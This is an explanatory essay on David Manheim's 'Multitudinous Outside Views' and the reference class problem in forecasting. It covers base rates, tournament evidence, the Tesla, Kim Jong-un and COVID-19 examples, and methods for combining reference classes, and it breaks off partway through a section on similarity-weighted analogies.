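# David Manheim's "Multitudinous Outside Views" and the Choice of Reference Class

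## Outside views, base rates and the reference class problem

An outside view is a forecast based on how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases, setting aside the details of the current case. An inside view is a forecast based on those details and on beliefs about how the case works. The reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Psychologists and forecasting coaches commonly advise people to start from the base rate. In *Multitudinous Outside Views* (2020), a short essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, the forecaster David Manheim argued that most questions have several defensible reference classes, so anyone who takes "the" outside view has already judged which past cases count as similar.

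### Two ways to make a forecast

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), a paper on how managers take risks, is an early statement of the contrast. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, so they base their forecast on their plan for the current project, neglect the statistics of earlier projects, and end up too optimistic.

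Suppose a commuter wants to know how likely she is to be late for work tomorrow. Taking the inside view, she goes through her planned morning (alarm at 6:30, train at 7:40, a short walk) and finds that she should reach her desk with ten minutes to spare. She might put the chance of lateness at 5%. Taking the outside view, she finds that she was late on twenty of the past hundred workdays, a base rate of 20%. *Forecasting with the Inside and Outside View*, a draft explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses much the same example to explain the gap. Oversleeping, a missed bus and forgotten keys can each make a person late. Estimating the odds of every such mishap would be very hard, but a count of past late days already includes their combined effect.

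*Beware the ‘inside view’* describes a team Kahneman led in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Fox had known this when he made his own estimate, which was in line with the others. The book took eight more years, and the ministry never used it. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method.

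A base rate is the best prediction available to someone who knows only what category a case falls into, and it gives them a starting point to adjust as they learn more. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height knowing only that she lives in New York City. The best guess is the average for women in the city, and learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team is a reason to raise it.

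Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision when the numbers are available. The commuter's base rate of 20% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4. If the railway has issued a delay warning for tomorrow, and such warnings preceded 30% of her late days and 10% of her punctual ones, the odds triple to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If she had started from her inside view of 5%, the same warning would have raised her estimate to only about 14%. Forecasters are advised to settle the starting point first because it affects the result this much.

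Planners use the outside view where past cases are plentiful and reasonably alike. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, built a database of them. According to an online chapter titled *The outside view*, planners of projects including the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail used the database to correct their estimates. Few forecasting questions have such a database. Kahneman recommends the outside view conditionally, saying it will show roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen."

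### What the forecasting tournaments found

The outside view owes much of its authority among forecasters to a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world affairs. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which had thousands of volunteers. Each year they named the most accurate 2% of them superforecasters.

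The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to an event, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The tournament used an older version that adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles these figures on a yes-or-no question and makes 2 the worst possible score. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the best superforecaster of the second year scored 0.14 on that scale. Someone who always says 93%, and is right 93% of the time, would score about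 the same.

The project also ran an experiment on training. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned forecasters to no training or to a module of less than an hour on comparison classes (another name for reference classes), averaging, statistical models and common biases. The trained group did better every year, by 6 to 12%. In the second year, for example, its average Brier score was 0.34, compared with 0.39 for the untrained group.

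Random assignment makes this good evidence that the training worked. It is weaker evidence for comparison classes in particular, because they were one of several things the training taught. In the first year, Chang and colleagues also tested a module without comparison classes, which taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes at work and imagine best and worst cases. This module was closer to a disciplined inside view and helped just as much (11%, against 10% for the module with comparison classes).

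To compare the parts of the training, the researchers asked trained forecasters in the fourth year to tick which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Only comparison classes were associated with significantly better scores. The 580 explanations where forecasters ticked that principle averaged 0.17 on a standardised scale (lower is better), against 0.37 for trained forecasters' explanations with nothing ticked and 0.49 for the untrained group. Two principles were associated with worse scores: letting other perspectives inform the forecast, and post-mortem analysis. Chang and colleagues attribute the second result to people writing post-mortems after they have got something wrong. Kokotajlo wondered whether the comparison-class result might have a similar explanation, since questions with an obvious reference class may be easier. The researchers say they standardised scores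 question by question, which ought to remove most of that effect.

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors (Mellers and Tetlock) with the 2016 paper, more bluntly called the 2016 evidence from ticked boxes "far from decisive", because people are poor judges of how they reached a conclusion. Karvetski and colleagues trained a text classifier to recognise a comparison class in what forecasters had written. One question in their data was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster reasoned from Kim Jong-un's need for attention, which is an inside view. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017.

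Forecasters who wrote more like the second one were more accurate. The correlation was 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project's data and 0.18 among 485 paid forecasters in a 2019 tournament, which is modest, equivalent to about 10% and 3% of the variation in accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecaster with others on the same questions, so easy questions probably do not explain the link. But the classifier relied on words such as "year", "last" and "average", so it could detect that someone had looked at past frequencies but not whether they had chosen the right ones. That choice was open to dispute even for North Korea, where the base rate is zero if the count starts in January 2018 but not if it starts a year earlier.

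Manheim also draws on Tetlock's older research. Between 1987 and 2003, Tetlock collected predictions from political experts and sorted the experts by thinking style, using an old contrast between the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing. Hedgehogs confidently applied a single grand theory to every new subject, while foxes combined knowledge from many sources and doubted their own ability to predict. Foxes scored better, though Kokotajlo notes that simple statistical rules beat both groups. Tetlock still considered hedgehogs useful because their detailed theories give foxes something to weigh and combine.

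### One case, many classes

All this advice is difficult to apply because any case belongs to many reference classes with different base rates, and there is no agreed rule for choosing among them. This difficulty, known as the reference class problem, is much older than forecasting tournaments and has practical consequences wherever people argue from statistics.

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill. Many American courts will let her case go to a jury if she can show that the spill at least doubled her risk. Whether it did depends on the background rate used. Her lawyers will compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, and the defendant will compare her with smokers, because she belongs to both groups. Suppose her risk after the spill was 4 in 1,000. If the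 background rate is 1 in 1,000 in the first group and 3 in 1,000 among smokers, she passes the test only when compared with the first group.

Cheng points out that a reference class defined by everything known about the plaintiff would contain only her, leaving no one else from whom to draw statistics.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach offered the best-known compromise in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The commuter can try it. Her adjustment for the delay warning was in effect a move to a narrower class, since 14 of her hundred days had a warning and she was late on 6 of them, which is the same 43%. She can go on narrowing:

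| Reference class | Days | Late | Base rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workdays | 100 | 20 | 20% | 4 points |
| Days with a delay warning | 14 | 6 | 43% | 13 points |
| Mondays with a delay warning | 3 | 2 | 67% | 27 points |
| Mondays with a warning and an early meeting | 1 | 0 | 0% | no usable estimate |

The standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a base rate $p$ in a class of $n$ days, roughly measures how far chance alone could have moved the base rate. Each step makes the days in the class more like tomorrow but leaves fewer of them to count. In the last row, a single on-time Monday takes the estimate from 67% to zero.

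Under Reichenbach's rule, she should stop narrowing the class before the statistics become unreliable, but she has to judge where that happens, and fourteen days might or might not be enough. The rule also doesn't settle which class to use when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. John Venn described that situation in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. Without figures for consumptive Englishmen, the rule doesn't determine whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because the two base rates conflict and neither class is narrower.

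Statistical methods can improve somewhat on intuition in choosing a reference class. Cheng treats a reference class as a statistical model. A class that is too narrow is like an overfitted curve, which follows random noise in the data, and a class that is too broad misses real differences between cases. A court could decide which side's class is better by using statistical criteria that reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity. Cheng claims only that these criteria can compare the proposed classes, because nobody has found a way to identify the single best model. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, reach a compatible conclusion about machine learning, where purely statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for one individual case. A forecaster answering a one-off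 political question is usually dealing with an individual case.

### Why degrees of belief do not escape it

The problem looks worst for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within some class. On their account, the commuter has no probability of being late until someone names the class. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and might hope to avoid the problem because, on their account, she can be 30% confident that she will be late without reference to any class.

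The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that Bayesians cannot easily avoid the reference class problem. The most permissive Bayesians require only that a person's beliefs obey the rules of probability. The commuter may then be 1% or 99% confident of being late, whatever her record, as long as her probabilities of being late and being on time add up to 100%. This view avoids the reference class problem, but it doesn't explain why anyone should use such a number to make plans. Stricter Bayesians require beliefs to be based on known frequencies. This gives the commuter some guidance, but her known frequencies are 20%, 43% and 67%, and these Bayesians still need to explain which one she should use.

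A Bayesian can reply that she should start from a sensible prior (her probability before seeing the evidence) and update on everything she knows. That is sound, but it moves the choice of reference class into the prior and into her estimates of how strongly each piece of evidence bears on lateness. Those have to come either from frequencies in some class or from her own judgment.

Hájek thinks that part of the puzzle dissolves if every probability is conditional. The commuter then has one probability of lateness given a workday and another given a workday with a warning, and both are correct. He concedes that this leaves open which one she should act on. The same issue has come up in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed reading probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan, a philosopher at King's College London, replied that this still leaves the hard part,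 deciding which objective facts should constrain the doctor's belief.

In August 2020 a LessWrong member posted a question titled *By what metric do you judge a reference class?* and asked for a practical answer. The questioner gave the example of a friend called Josh, who is male, likes jazz, was born in Germany and has a freckle on his toe. Any of these traits could define a class, so the questioner argued that a person can nearly always find one that gives the result they want. Manheim wrote his essay in response. The questioner thanked him but said that it did not really solve the problem, and offered $100 to anyone who could solve it before 2022.

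Manheim describes himself in the essay as a superforecaster. In the comments he mentions "the original tournament", which was so long ago that he no longer clearly remembered how he had handled many of its questions. He was working on two other related projects at the time of the post, which he called a quick explanation of why people who can't find a good reference class should stop citing a poor one as though it showed that a prediction was correct.

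## Manheim's argument that choosing a reference class takes a model

*Multitudinous Outside Views* consists mostly of examples, and Manheim never numbers his premises. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An outside view needs a reference class.
2. Most questions have several defensible reference classes, with different base rates.
3. No neutral rule picks one of them.
4. Forecasters therefore pick one using a model of the world, meaning some account of how the thing they are forecasting works.
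5. So the outside view rests on an inside view.

Manheim states the first and fourth steps directly. He says that forecasters have to choose a class using an idea of similarity they already hold, and that "models induce reference classes". He illustrates the second step with examples, but the word "most" is this report's addition, since he says only that the right outside view depends on the problem. His version of the third step is more cautious than the wording above. He says forecasters evidently have no clear way to judge between classes, which leaves open that someone might find one.

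The fifth step is the least tightly argued. Manheim remarks early on that if the choice of outside view is subjective, it starts to look like "inside-views all the way down", but he never says whether he accepts this. The step also follows from the fourth only if any model used to choose a class counts as an inside view, which he doesn't argue for.

### Tesla at $1,800

Manheim first asks what a Tesla share will cost in six months. When he wrote, in August 2020, the price was about $1,800, but for 90% of the previous year it had been between $200 and $1,000. Treating that range as a base rate would mean a 90% chance of the price falling by at least 44%, and investors who expected that would not have been paying $1,800.

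Other companies' share prices are no better, because the price of one share depends on how many shares a company has issued. A week before the essay, for example, Tesla announced that it would split each share into five, as Ludlow reported in *Tesla stock split makes richly valued shares reachable again* (2020), so the owner of one $1,800 share would soon own five worth about $360 each. Manheim thinks carmakers' stocks would be an even worse class but doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that Tesla no longer resembled them as an investment. According to Ludlow, a recent run-up had made it the world's largest carmaker by market value. Looking at price changes instead of prices helps a little, but few stocks have ever risen ninefold in a year, and Manheim says the ones that did were all very different from Tesla.

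He turns instead to the options market. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. The more traders expect the share price to move, the more they will pay for one, so option prices imply a volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm of the price). Suppose options expiring in February implied a yearly volatility of 70%. Over half a year, ignoring drift, the one-standard-deviation range would be

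$$\$1{,}800 \times e^{\pm 0.70\sqrt{0.5}} \approx \$1{,}100 \text{ to } \$2{,}950,$$

and the price would have about a two-in-three chance of ending up inside it.

Tesla closed at about $787 on 18 February 2021, equivalent to about $3,940 for one pre-split share. The price had more than doubled, a rise of about 1.6 standard deviations. On these assumptions, a rise at least that large had a probability of about 6%. So the outcome was somewhat unlikely under the option-based forecast, while the forecast based on the previous year's prices would have been wildly wrong.

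One outcome is weak evidence for a method. Manheim's tournament experience is somewhat better evidence, though it comes from memory. In the comments, he says that some superforecasters built their own models from historical prices. He instead copied the distribution implied by option prices, occasionally adjusting it for things like splits and dividends, and got far better Brier scores on those questions.

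The Tesla case doesn't really support the second step, because Manheim rejects every class he tries, but it does support the fourth. If share prices follow a random walk, in which each change is independent of the ones before, then a forecaster should study the size of past changes and ignore past price levels. Manheim says in the comments that, given this model, the useful history is the gap between the volatility implied by options and the volatility that followed, for Tesla and similar stocks. The choice of similar stocks then matters much less.

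### Kim Jong-un at 37

Manheim next asks how likely Kim Jong-un is to stay alive. One reference class is North Korean men of Kim's age, which Manheim gives as 37. Male life expectancy there is 68. Another class is Kim's close family. By Manheim's figures, Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Manheim sets no time limit, but a ten-year period makes the two classes easy to compare.

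Life expectancy at birth is the wrong figure to use here. It is an average age at death, not the risk of dying in a particular decade, and it includes people who died before 37, an age Kim had already reached. *Why you shouldn’t “hold-out” data in survival-model predictions*, a blog post about the lifespans of political leaders, illustrates the mistake with the example of predicting that Jimmy Carter will live to 94 when he is already 96.

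The right tool is a life table, which lists the risk of death at each age. A rough substitute is the rule of thumb that adult death rates double about every eight years. In a population that follows this rule and has a life expectancy of 68, about 5% of 37-year-old men die within ten years. Kim's three relatives all reached 37, and one died before 47, which gives a base rate of 33%. This is more than six times the 5% figure, although with only three people the standard error is 27 percentage points.

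The family figure also depends on how the brother died. Kim Jong-nam, a half-brother, was poisoned at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017, and the US government concluded that North Korea had killed him with a nerve agent. If that is right, he probably died because he was a potential rival to Kim, a reason that can't apply to Kim himself. Without this death, the family base rate falls to zero out of two. To decide whether to count it, a forecaster needs a view about what kills members of the ruling family, which is the kind of model the fourth step describes.

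A commenter on *Multitudinous Outside Views* describes a similar dispute among forecasters over whether Ghislaine Maxwell would be alive on 1 January 2021. Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, was in jail awaiting trial. One forecaster started from the death rate for American women of 58, about 0.3% over the period, and thought the evidence was too weak to raise that to 10%, which would multiply the odds by about 37. The commenter replied that natural death was not the main risk, so that death rate was a poor place to start. Maxwell survived, which is consistent with both forecasts.

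Manheim then narrows Kim's class to dictators, to dictators of small countries, and finally to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme. Each added condition plausibly affects Kim's survival. But Kim is the only member of the last class, so there are no past cases to count. Cheng raised the same difficulty about the cancer plaintiff. A forecaster following Reichenbach's rule would return to a broader class, but the rule doesn't settle which one. Manheim later called the lifespans of dictators "fundamentally hard" to forecast and said reference classes were not nearly as valuable there.

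### COVID-19 in March 2020

In mid-March 2020, a forecaster might have compared COVID-19 with the emerging diseases of the previous ten years, including MERS, Zika and Ebola. The deadliest of these three, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, killed about 11,000 people. By the end of 2020, countries had reported more than 1.8 million deaths from COVID-19. Extending the reference class back by one year would have added the 2009 flu pandemic, which killed an estimated 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year.

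With hindsight, Manheim thinks that the best class was diseases whose spread depends on control measures, and that it took an epidemiological model to see this. He thinks a forecaster of the American response needed either a libertarian's view of failing institutions or a Democrat's view of what President Trump had done to the government. He contrasts these with an index built on earlier data that ignored political failures. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries, fits that description. He then asks how anyone could have known this in advance, but offers no answer.

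Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, are less forgiving of the failure to foresee the pandemic. They say microbiology textbooks had warned of such a catastrophe twenty years earlier, and that warning signals spiked in the autumn of 2019. They were also writing with hindsight, and a warning that a pandemic may come is different from a forecast of how far this one would spread.

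Manheim probably overstates how little people could have known beforehand about the spread of the virus. By mid-March COVID-19 was passing freely between people in many countries, which MERS had never done, so anyone with a basic grasp of epidemiology had a reason to drop the comparison. His case is stronger for the American response, where the views that proved useful were partisan and many informed people rejected them. He also says that superforecasters mostly disagreed with his COVID forecasts in the months before the essay, so forecasters with good track records did not all arrive at the same model.

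### Can a rule do the choosing?

Forecasters would not need a model to choose a reference class if a neutral rule could do it. People were already arguing about this in 2005, in a mailing-list thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. One participant suggested a class for supposedly unprecedented events, made up of all the occasions on which someone had predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. The share of those events that happened would then serve as the base rate. Another objected that if the class isn't immediately obvious, "you can't make one up" and call the result an outside view. In a further message, a participant defended statistical analysis of any dataset, once the analyst has chosen a class of models and a prior, and added that some classes of models may work better than others. Accepting that defence means accepting Manheim's fourth step, because the analyst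 has to choose a class of models before doing the analysis.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, proposed a stricter test in 2021. Under this test, if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not call it an outside view. He pointed out that the experiments supporting outside views involved predicting a new case from past cases of the same kind, such as predicting how late someone will be with this year's Christmas presents from how late they were in earlier years.

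The test gives sensible answers for Tesla, which by 2020 differed from ordinary carmakers more than they differed from each other, and for Kim among North Korean men of his age. It works badly for COVID-19, which differs from the diseases of the previous decade no more than they differ from one another. Zika spreads mainly through mosquitoes and Ebola through contact with body fluids, while COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus, as MERS is. The class that Manheim dismisses therefore passes the test. The more mixed a class is, the more easily a new case fits in. Someone also has to decide which differences count, because COVID-19 is related to MERS but is closer to flu in how easily it spreads.

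Yudkowsky considered a related objection in an earlier dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. One character says that watching many people sleep is a good guide to how long another person will sleep, but a worse guide to how long a cat will. The other asks what will stop a software manager from claiming that his project is as unlike other projects as a cat is unlike a human. The first answers that such managers are fools "and nothing can be done about it". This may well be true, but it means applying the test takes judgment.

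A commenter replied similarly to the 2021 version that even deciding what counts as "the same bag" takes judgment. This Christmas is not drawn at random from a person's past Christmases, and they still have to decide whether to count the last ten years, their adult life or every year since birth. The commenter accepted that this judgment is much easier than most. That seems right, so an outside view can take a lot of judgment or only a little.

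Statistics can help when there are many cases. Roth and Tolbert first give a puzzle in which they can't. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, 10 paid to get in. Ten of those attending are former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the class. (These particular numbers in fact settle the matter. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven people unless Alfred is in both groups, so he must have paid. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

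Roth and Tolbert then consider a hospital with two models that predict which patients will be readmitted. For one group of 1,000 patients, the first model predicts a readmission rate of 30% and the second predicts 10%. The hospital checks its records and finds that 28% were readmitted. The second model is wrong about this group, and correcting it lowers its Brier score. The hospital then looks for another group on which the models disagree and repeats the process. Roth and Tolbert calculate that, for two models that are already fairly accurate, about 34,000 patient records are enough to bring their predictions within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients.

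Forecasters could apply the idea by testing two methods of choosing reference classes on several hundred old questions and keeping the one that scores better. This weakens the third step, since a track record can be evidence for one method over another. But the mathematical guarantee only covers new cases drawn from the same population as the old ones, and whether Kim's survival belongs in that population is another question about reference classes.

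### The tournament forecasters had the same freedom

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, drew a more optimistic lesson from Tetlock's tournaments. The best participants forecast well even though they could have chosen many different reference classes for any political question and had only intuition or loose reasoning to guide them. Garfinkel counted this as "at least a little bit of positive evidence" that forecasters can manage this freedom to choose, but he allowed that it could be a much bigger problem for other kinds of questions.

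The tournament results are strong, but they cover a particular kind of question. Tetlock and colleagues say the Good Judgment Project's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, who included intelligence analysts with access to classified information. They also say the organisers chose questions that would resolve soon and that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes answer. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer.

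The Brier score would also make it hard to notice if forecasters chose badly for rare events. If an event has a true probability $q$ and someone forecasts $p$, the expected score is

$$E[(p-o)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

where $o$ is again the outcome, 1 or 0. Only the first term depends on the forecast. Someone who says 50% when the truth is 30% adds 0.04 to their expected score. Someone who says 1% when the truth is 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten and adds only about 0.00008.

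Garfinkel's argument doesn't contradict any of Manheim's first four steps, because people can use a model to choose reference classes and still choose them well. The argument counts against the stronger view that the freedom to choose a class makes outside views worthless, but Manheim doesn't hold that view. He says in the comments that for most questions "the outside view is relatively easy", although it need not be a standard reference class. This also casts doubt on whether most questions have several defensible classes with importantly different base rates.

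### How far down do the inside views go?

The fourth step depends on what "model" means, and Manheim doesn't define it. Franklin and Sisson argue in *Assessment of Strategies for Evaluating Extreme Risks* (2007) that human intuition is evidently better than formal methods at handling the reference class problem. They would base the final judgment in risk assessment on intuition and use statistics to compensate for its known weaknesses. If they are right, people often choose good reference classes without being able to say how. The fourth step is true almost by definition if every hunch about similarity counts as a model, but it is false for many ordinary forecasts if a model must be a worked-out account of causes.

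Even when people use a proper model to choose the reference class, it need not be an inside view. In the Tesla case, the model is that price changes are close to random and that markets are hard to beat. Manheim calls the belief that markets are roughly rational the outside view in finance, and the belief that one can beat them the inside view. The model used to choose the class is therefore an outside view by his own description, and the records of thousands of stocks support it. Choosing those records took some judgment, but none about Tesla's cars or factories.

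So the argument supports the claim that every outside view involves some judgment, but it doesn't show that every outside view is really an inside view. In the case of Kahneman's textbook team, someone had to judge which other curriculum teams were comparable, but that judgment didn't depend on the team's own plan, and it is hard to think of a sensible class that would have supported the team's optimistic estimate. In Kim's case, however, the choice between two classes moves the ten-year risk from 5% to 33%, so most of the forecast comes from that choice.

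## Combining several reference classes, or building a causal model first

Manheim ends *Multitudinous outside views* without choosing a reference class. He recommends considering several models, which he calls another superforecasting trick, and adapts the saying about foxes and hedgehogs so that hedgehogs know one reference class and foxes consult many hedgehogs. He doesn't say how many models to consider or what to do when they disagree.

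The researcher Luke Muehlhauser had given fuller instructions seven years earlier in *Model combination and adjustment* (2013). When a commenter linked to that post, Manheim said it covered basically everything he had been thinking of saying, "and a bit more".

### Several classes, then an adjustment

Muehlhauser describes a forecaster who weights several reference classes by how relevant each seems, combines the results, and only then adjusts them with an inside view. *Model Combination and Adjustment* gives the example of a visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco. He has online reviews, a friend's opinion and his usual preference for Asian food. He weights each by how reliably it predicts what he enjoys, and settles on a Thai restaurant. Then someone gives him a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. Because he knows how the fruit works, he lowers his forecast of how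 much he will enjoy dinner.

Weighting is fairly easy here because the visitor has eaten many meals and can remember which sources misled him. A forecaster asked about Kim Jong-un's survival has no similar experience to learn from.

Muehlhauser deliberately wrote "combination" rather than "averaging". A commenter explained the difference using work by Monteith and colleagues (2011). Standard Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one of the models is right, and shifts weight towards the one that best fits the data. Suppose two reference classes put a commuter's chance of being late at 10% and 30%, and she is then late on 40 of 200 days. That record is about 42 times as likely under the 30% model, so averaging gives that model nearly all the weight and forecasts about 29.5%. An equal mix would forecast 20%, which matches her record. Monteith and colleagues' alternative includes such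 mixes as well as single models, and it did better in their tests.

### Two estimates of Maxwell's risk

Two hundred days can show which mix works, but the question about Ghislaine Maxwell had only one outcome. In that dispute, the life table put her risk of dying before January 2021 at 0.3%, and the other figure under discussion was 10%. The plain average is

$$\frac{0.003 + 0.10}{2} \approx 5.2\%.$$

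Another common method averages the logarithms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{0.003}{0.997} + \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90}\right), \quad \text{so } p \approx 1.8\%.$$

The first answer is nearly three times the second, so a forecaster who gives both estimates equal weight still has to choose how to combine them. The plain average is correct if one of the estimates is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. Averaging log odds gives more influence to the estimate closer to zero, which makes sense if the forecaster thinks nobody would estimate 0.3% without strong evidence.

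Both rules treat the two figures as competing estimates of the same risk, which may be a mistake. The life-table figure mostly reflects illness, while the argument for a higher figure was about other dangers. If these risks are separate, they should be added. Someone who put the risk of suicide or murder at 3% would get a total of about 3.3% by thinking about causes of death instead of choosing weights.

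Maxwell survived, but this is weak evidence about which estimate was better. Survival had a probability of 99.7% under one estimate and 90% under the other, so it favours the first by only 1.11 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would require about 30 comparable prisoners, all surviving, and someone would have to decide which prisoners were comparable.

### Weights or a causal model?

One commenter on Manheim's essay thought the real issue was how to weight the classes. The commenter said the weights should reflect each class's relevance, the complexity of its model, and perhaps whether its biases offset those of other classes. But nobody knows the full set of classes, the commenter added. With $N$ stocks there are $2^N$ possible groups of stocks to compare Tesla with, before considering different time periods. For 500 stocks that is about $3 \times 10^{150}$. People think of only the few classes that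 past experience makes available, so the commenter suggested treating any weights as more uncertain than they look.

Another commenter wanted to discount models that were brittle, implausible or too closely correlated with the rest. Correlation matters a lot. If $n$ estimates have the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

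$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the variance by 90%, but averaging ten estimates with a correlation of 0.8 cuts it by only 18%. The classes "dictators" and "dictators of small countries" contain nearly the same people, so consulting both adds little. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) measured a similar effect in AI forecasts. Showing a language model an outside forecast before it answered improved its Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098, but reduced its contribution to a combination of forecasts by 53%.

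Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but probably the wrong answer. He would start with a useful model of the subject, as he did with Tesla's option prices. The choice of class then matters much less. In difficult fields, he strongly expected causal understanding combined with reference classes to beat a search for better classes alone. Muehlhauser works in the opposite order, using knowledge of how things work to correct the estimate at the end. The Maxwell case favours Manheim, because the risks should have been added, and an adjustment made after averaging would come too late to show this.

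But Manheim also warned, in the same comments, that a slightly more complex model can make forecasts worse. In his example, people forecasting COVID-19 deaths begin with a straight line, realise that growth is exponential, and allow a wide margin because they know the model is crude. They then switch to an SIR model, which tracks how people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. They run it 100 times with different values of $R_0$, the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and trust the narrow range of results. When schools then reopen, or people see cases rising and stay at home, the outcome falls outside the range.

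The basic SIR equations show how this happens. If $R_0$ is between 2 and 3 and nothing else changes, the epidemic eventually infects between 80% and 94% of the population. If people cut their contacts enough to lower $R_0$ to 1.2 from the start, it infects about 31%, a result that no number of runs with $R_0$ between 2 and 3 would produce.

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* partly supports the warning. A small crowd of researchers and volunteers consistently forecast case numbers better than two epidemiological models and an ensemble of many teams' forecasts. The crowd did not do better on deaths, which a model can more easily predict from earlier cases. The crowd was overconfident too, so avoiding a formal model does not prevent forecast ranges from being too narrow.

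Muehlhauser's own example of a good inside view has a similar weakness. He argued that someone who understood the physics of chips could have foreseen that processor speeds would stop rising around 2005, whereas extending the trend would have missed it. A commenter suspected hindsight, and a researcher working for Muehlhauser later checked the industry's published roadmaps and reported the results in the comments. Engineers had used their causal model to identify the main obstacle, current leaking through ever smaller transistors, and to predict quite accurately when it would become serious, but the model hadn't given them a reliable forecast of speeds. The roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 still contained speed targets that turned out far too high, and the researcher found warnings that progress might stall but no predictions that it would.

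Forecasters can reconcile Manheim's two pieces of advice by using a causal model to decide what to count and getting the width of their range from another source. For Tesla, the width came from the options market. An epidemic forecaster could use an SIR model for the central estimate and base the width on how far earlier epidemic forecasts had missed, although that means choosing a reference class of forecasts.

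### Experiments with several comparisons

People often reason from a single comparison. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* quotes the head of a major film studio, who typically used one earlier film to forecast a new film's revenue and had never used more than two.

Asking for more comparisons seems to help. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers, and these were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but working together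 did not improve accuracy.

The gain from 32% to 46% is substantial, but it comes from only eight conflicts. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because experts who can think of two good analogies and have lived through one of them may simply know more than the other experts.

A set procedure also leaves the choice of comparisons open to dispute. Green and Armstrong later applied their procedure to what they called the "global warming alarm movement", and asked for analogies to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". That wording points to earlier alarms, whereas a climate scientist might have looked for earlier changes in the climate. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman found the general approach appealing but its execution "disturbingly flawed".

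Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity decisions and found that forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few cases the investor already knew. McKinsey Quarterly describes an exercise of this kind in which a private-equity team expected a median return of about 50% on a current investment, more than double the return on the most similar investments. The two methods gave very different answers, but the article doesn't compare either with the investment's eventual return.

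Lovallo and colleagues' second study concerned film revenues. Their method weights past cases by similarity:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i s_i y_i}{\sum_i s_i},$$

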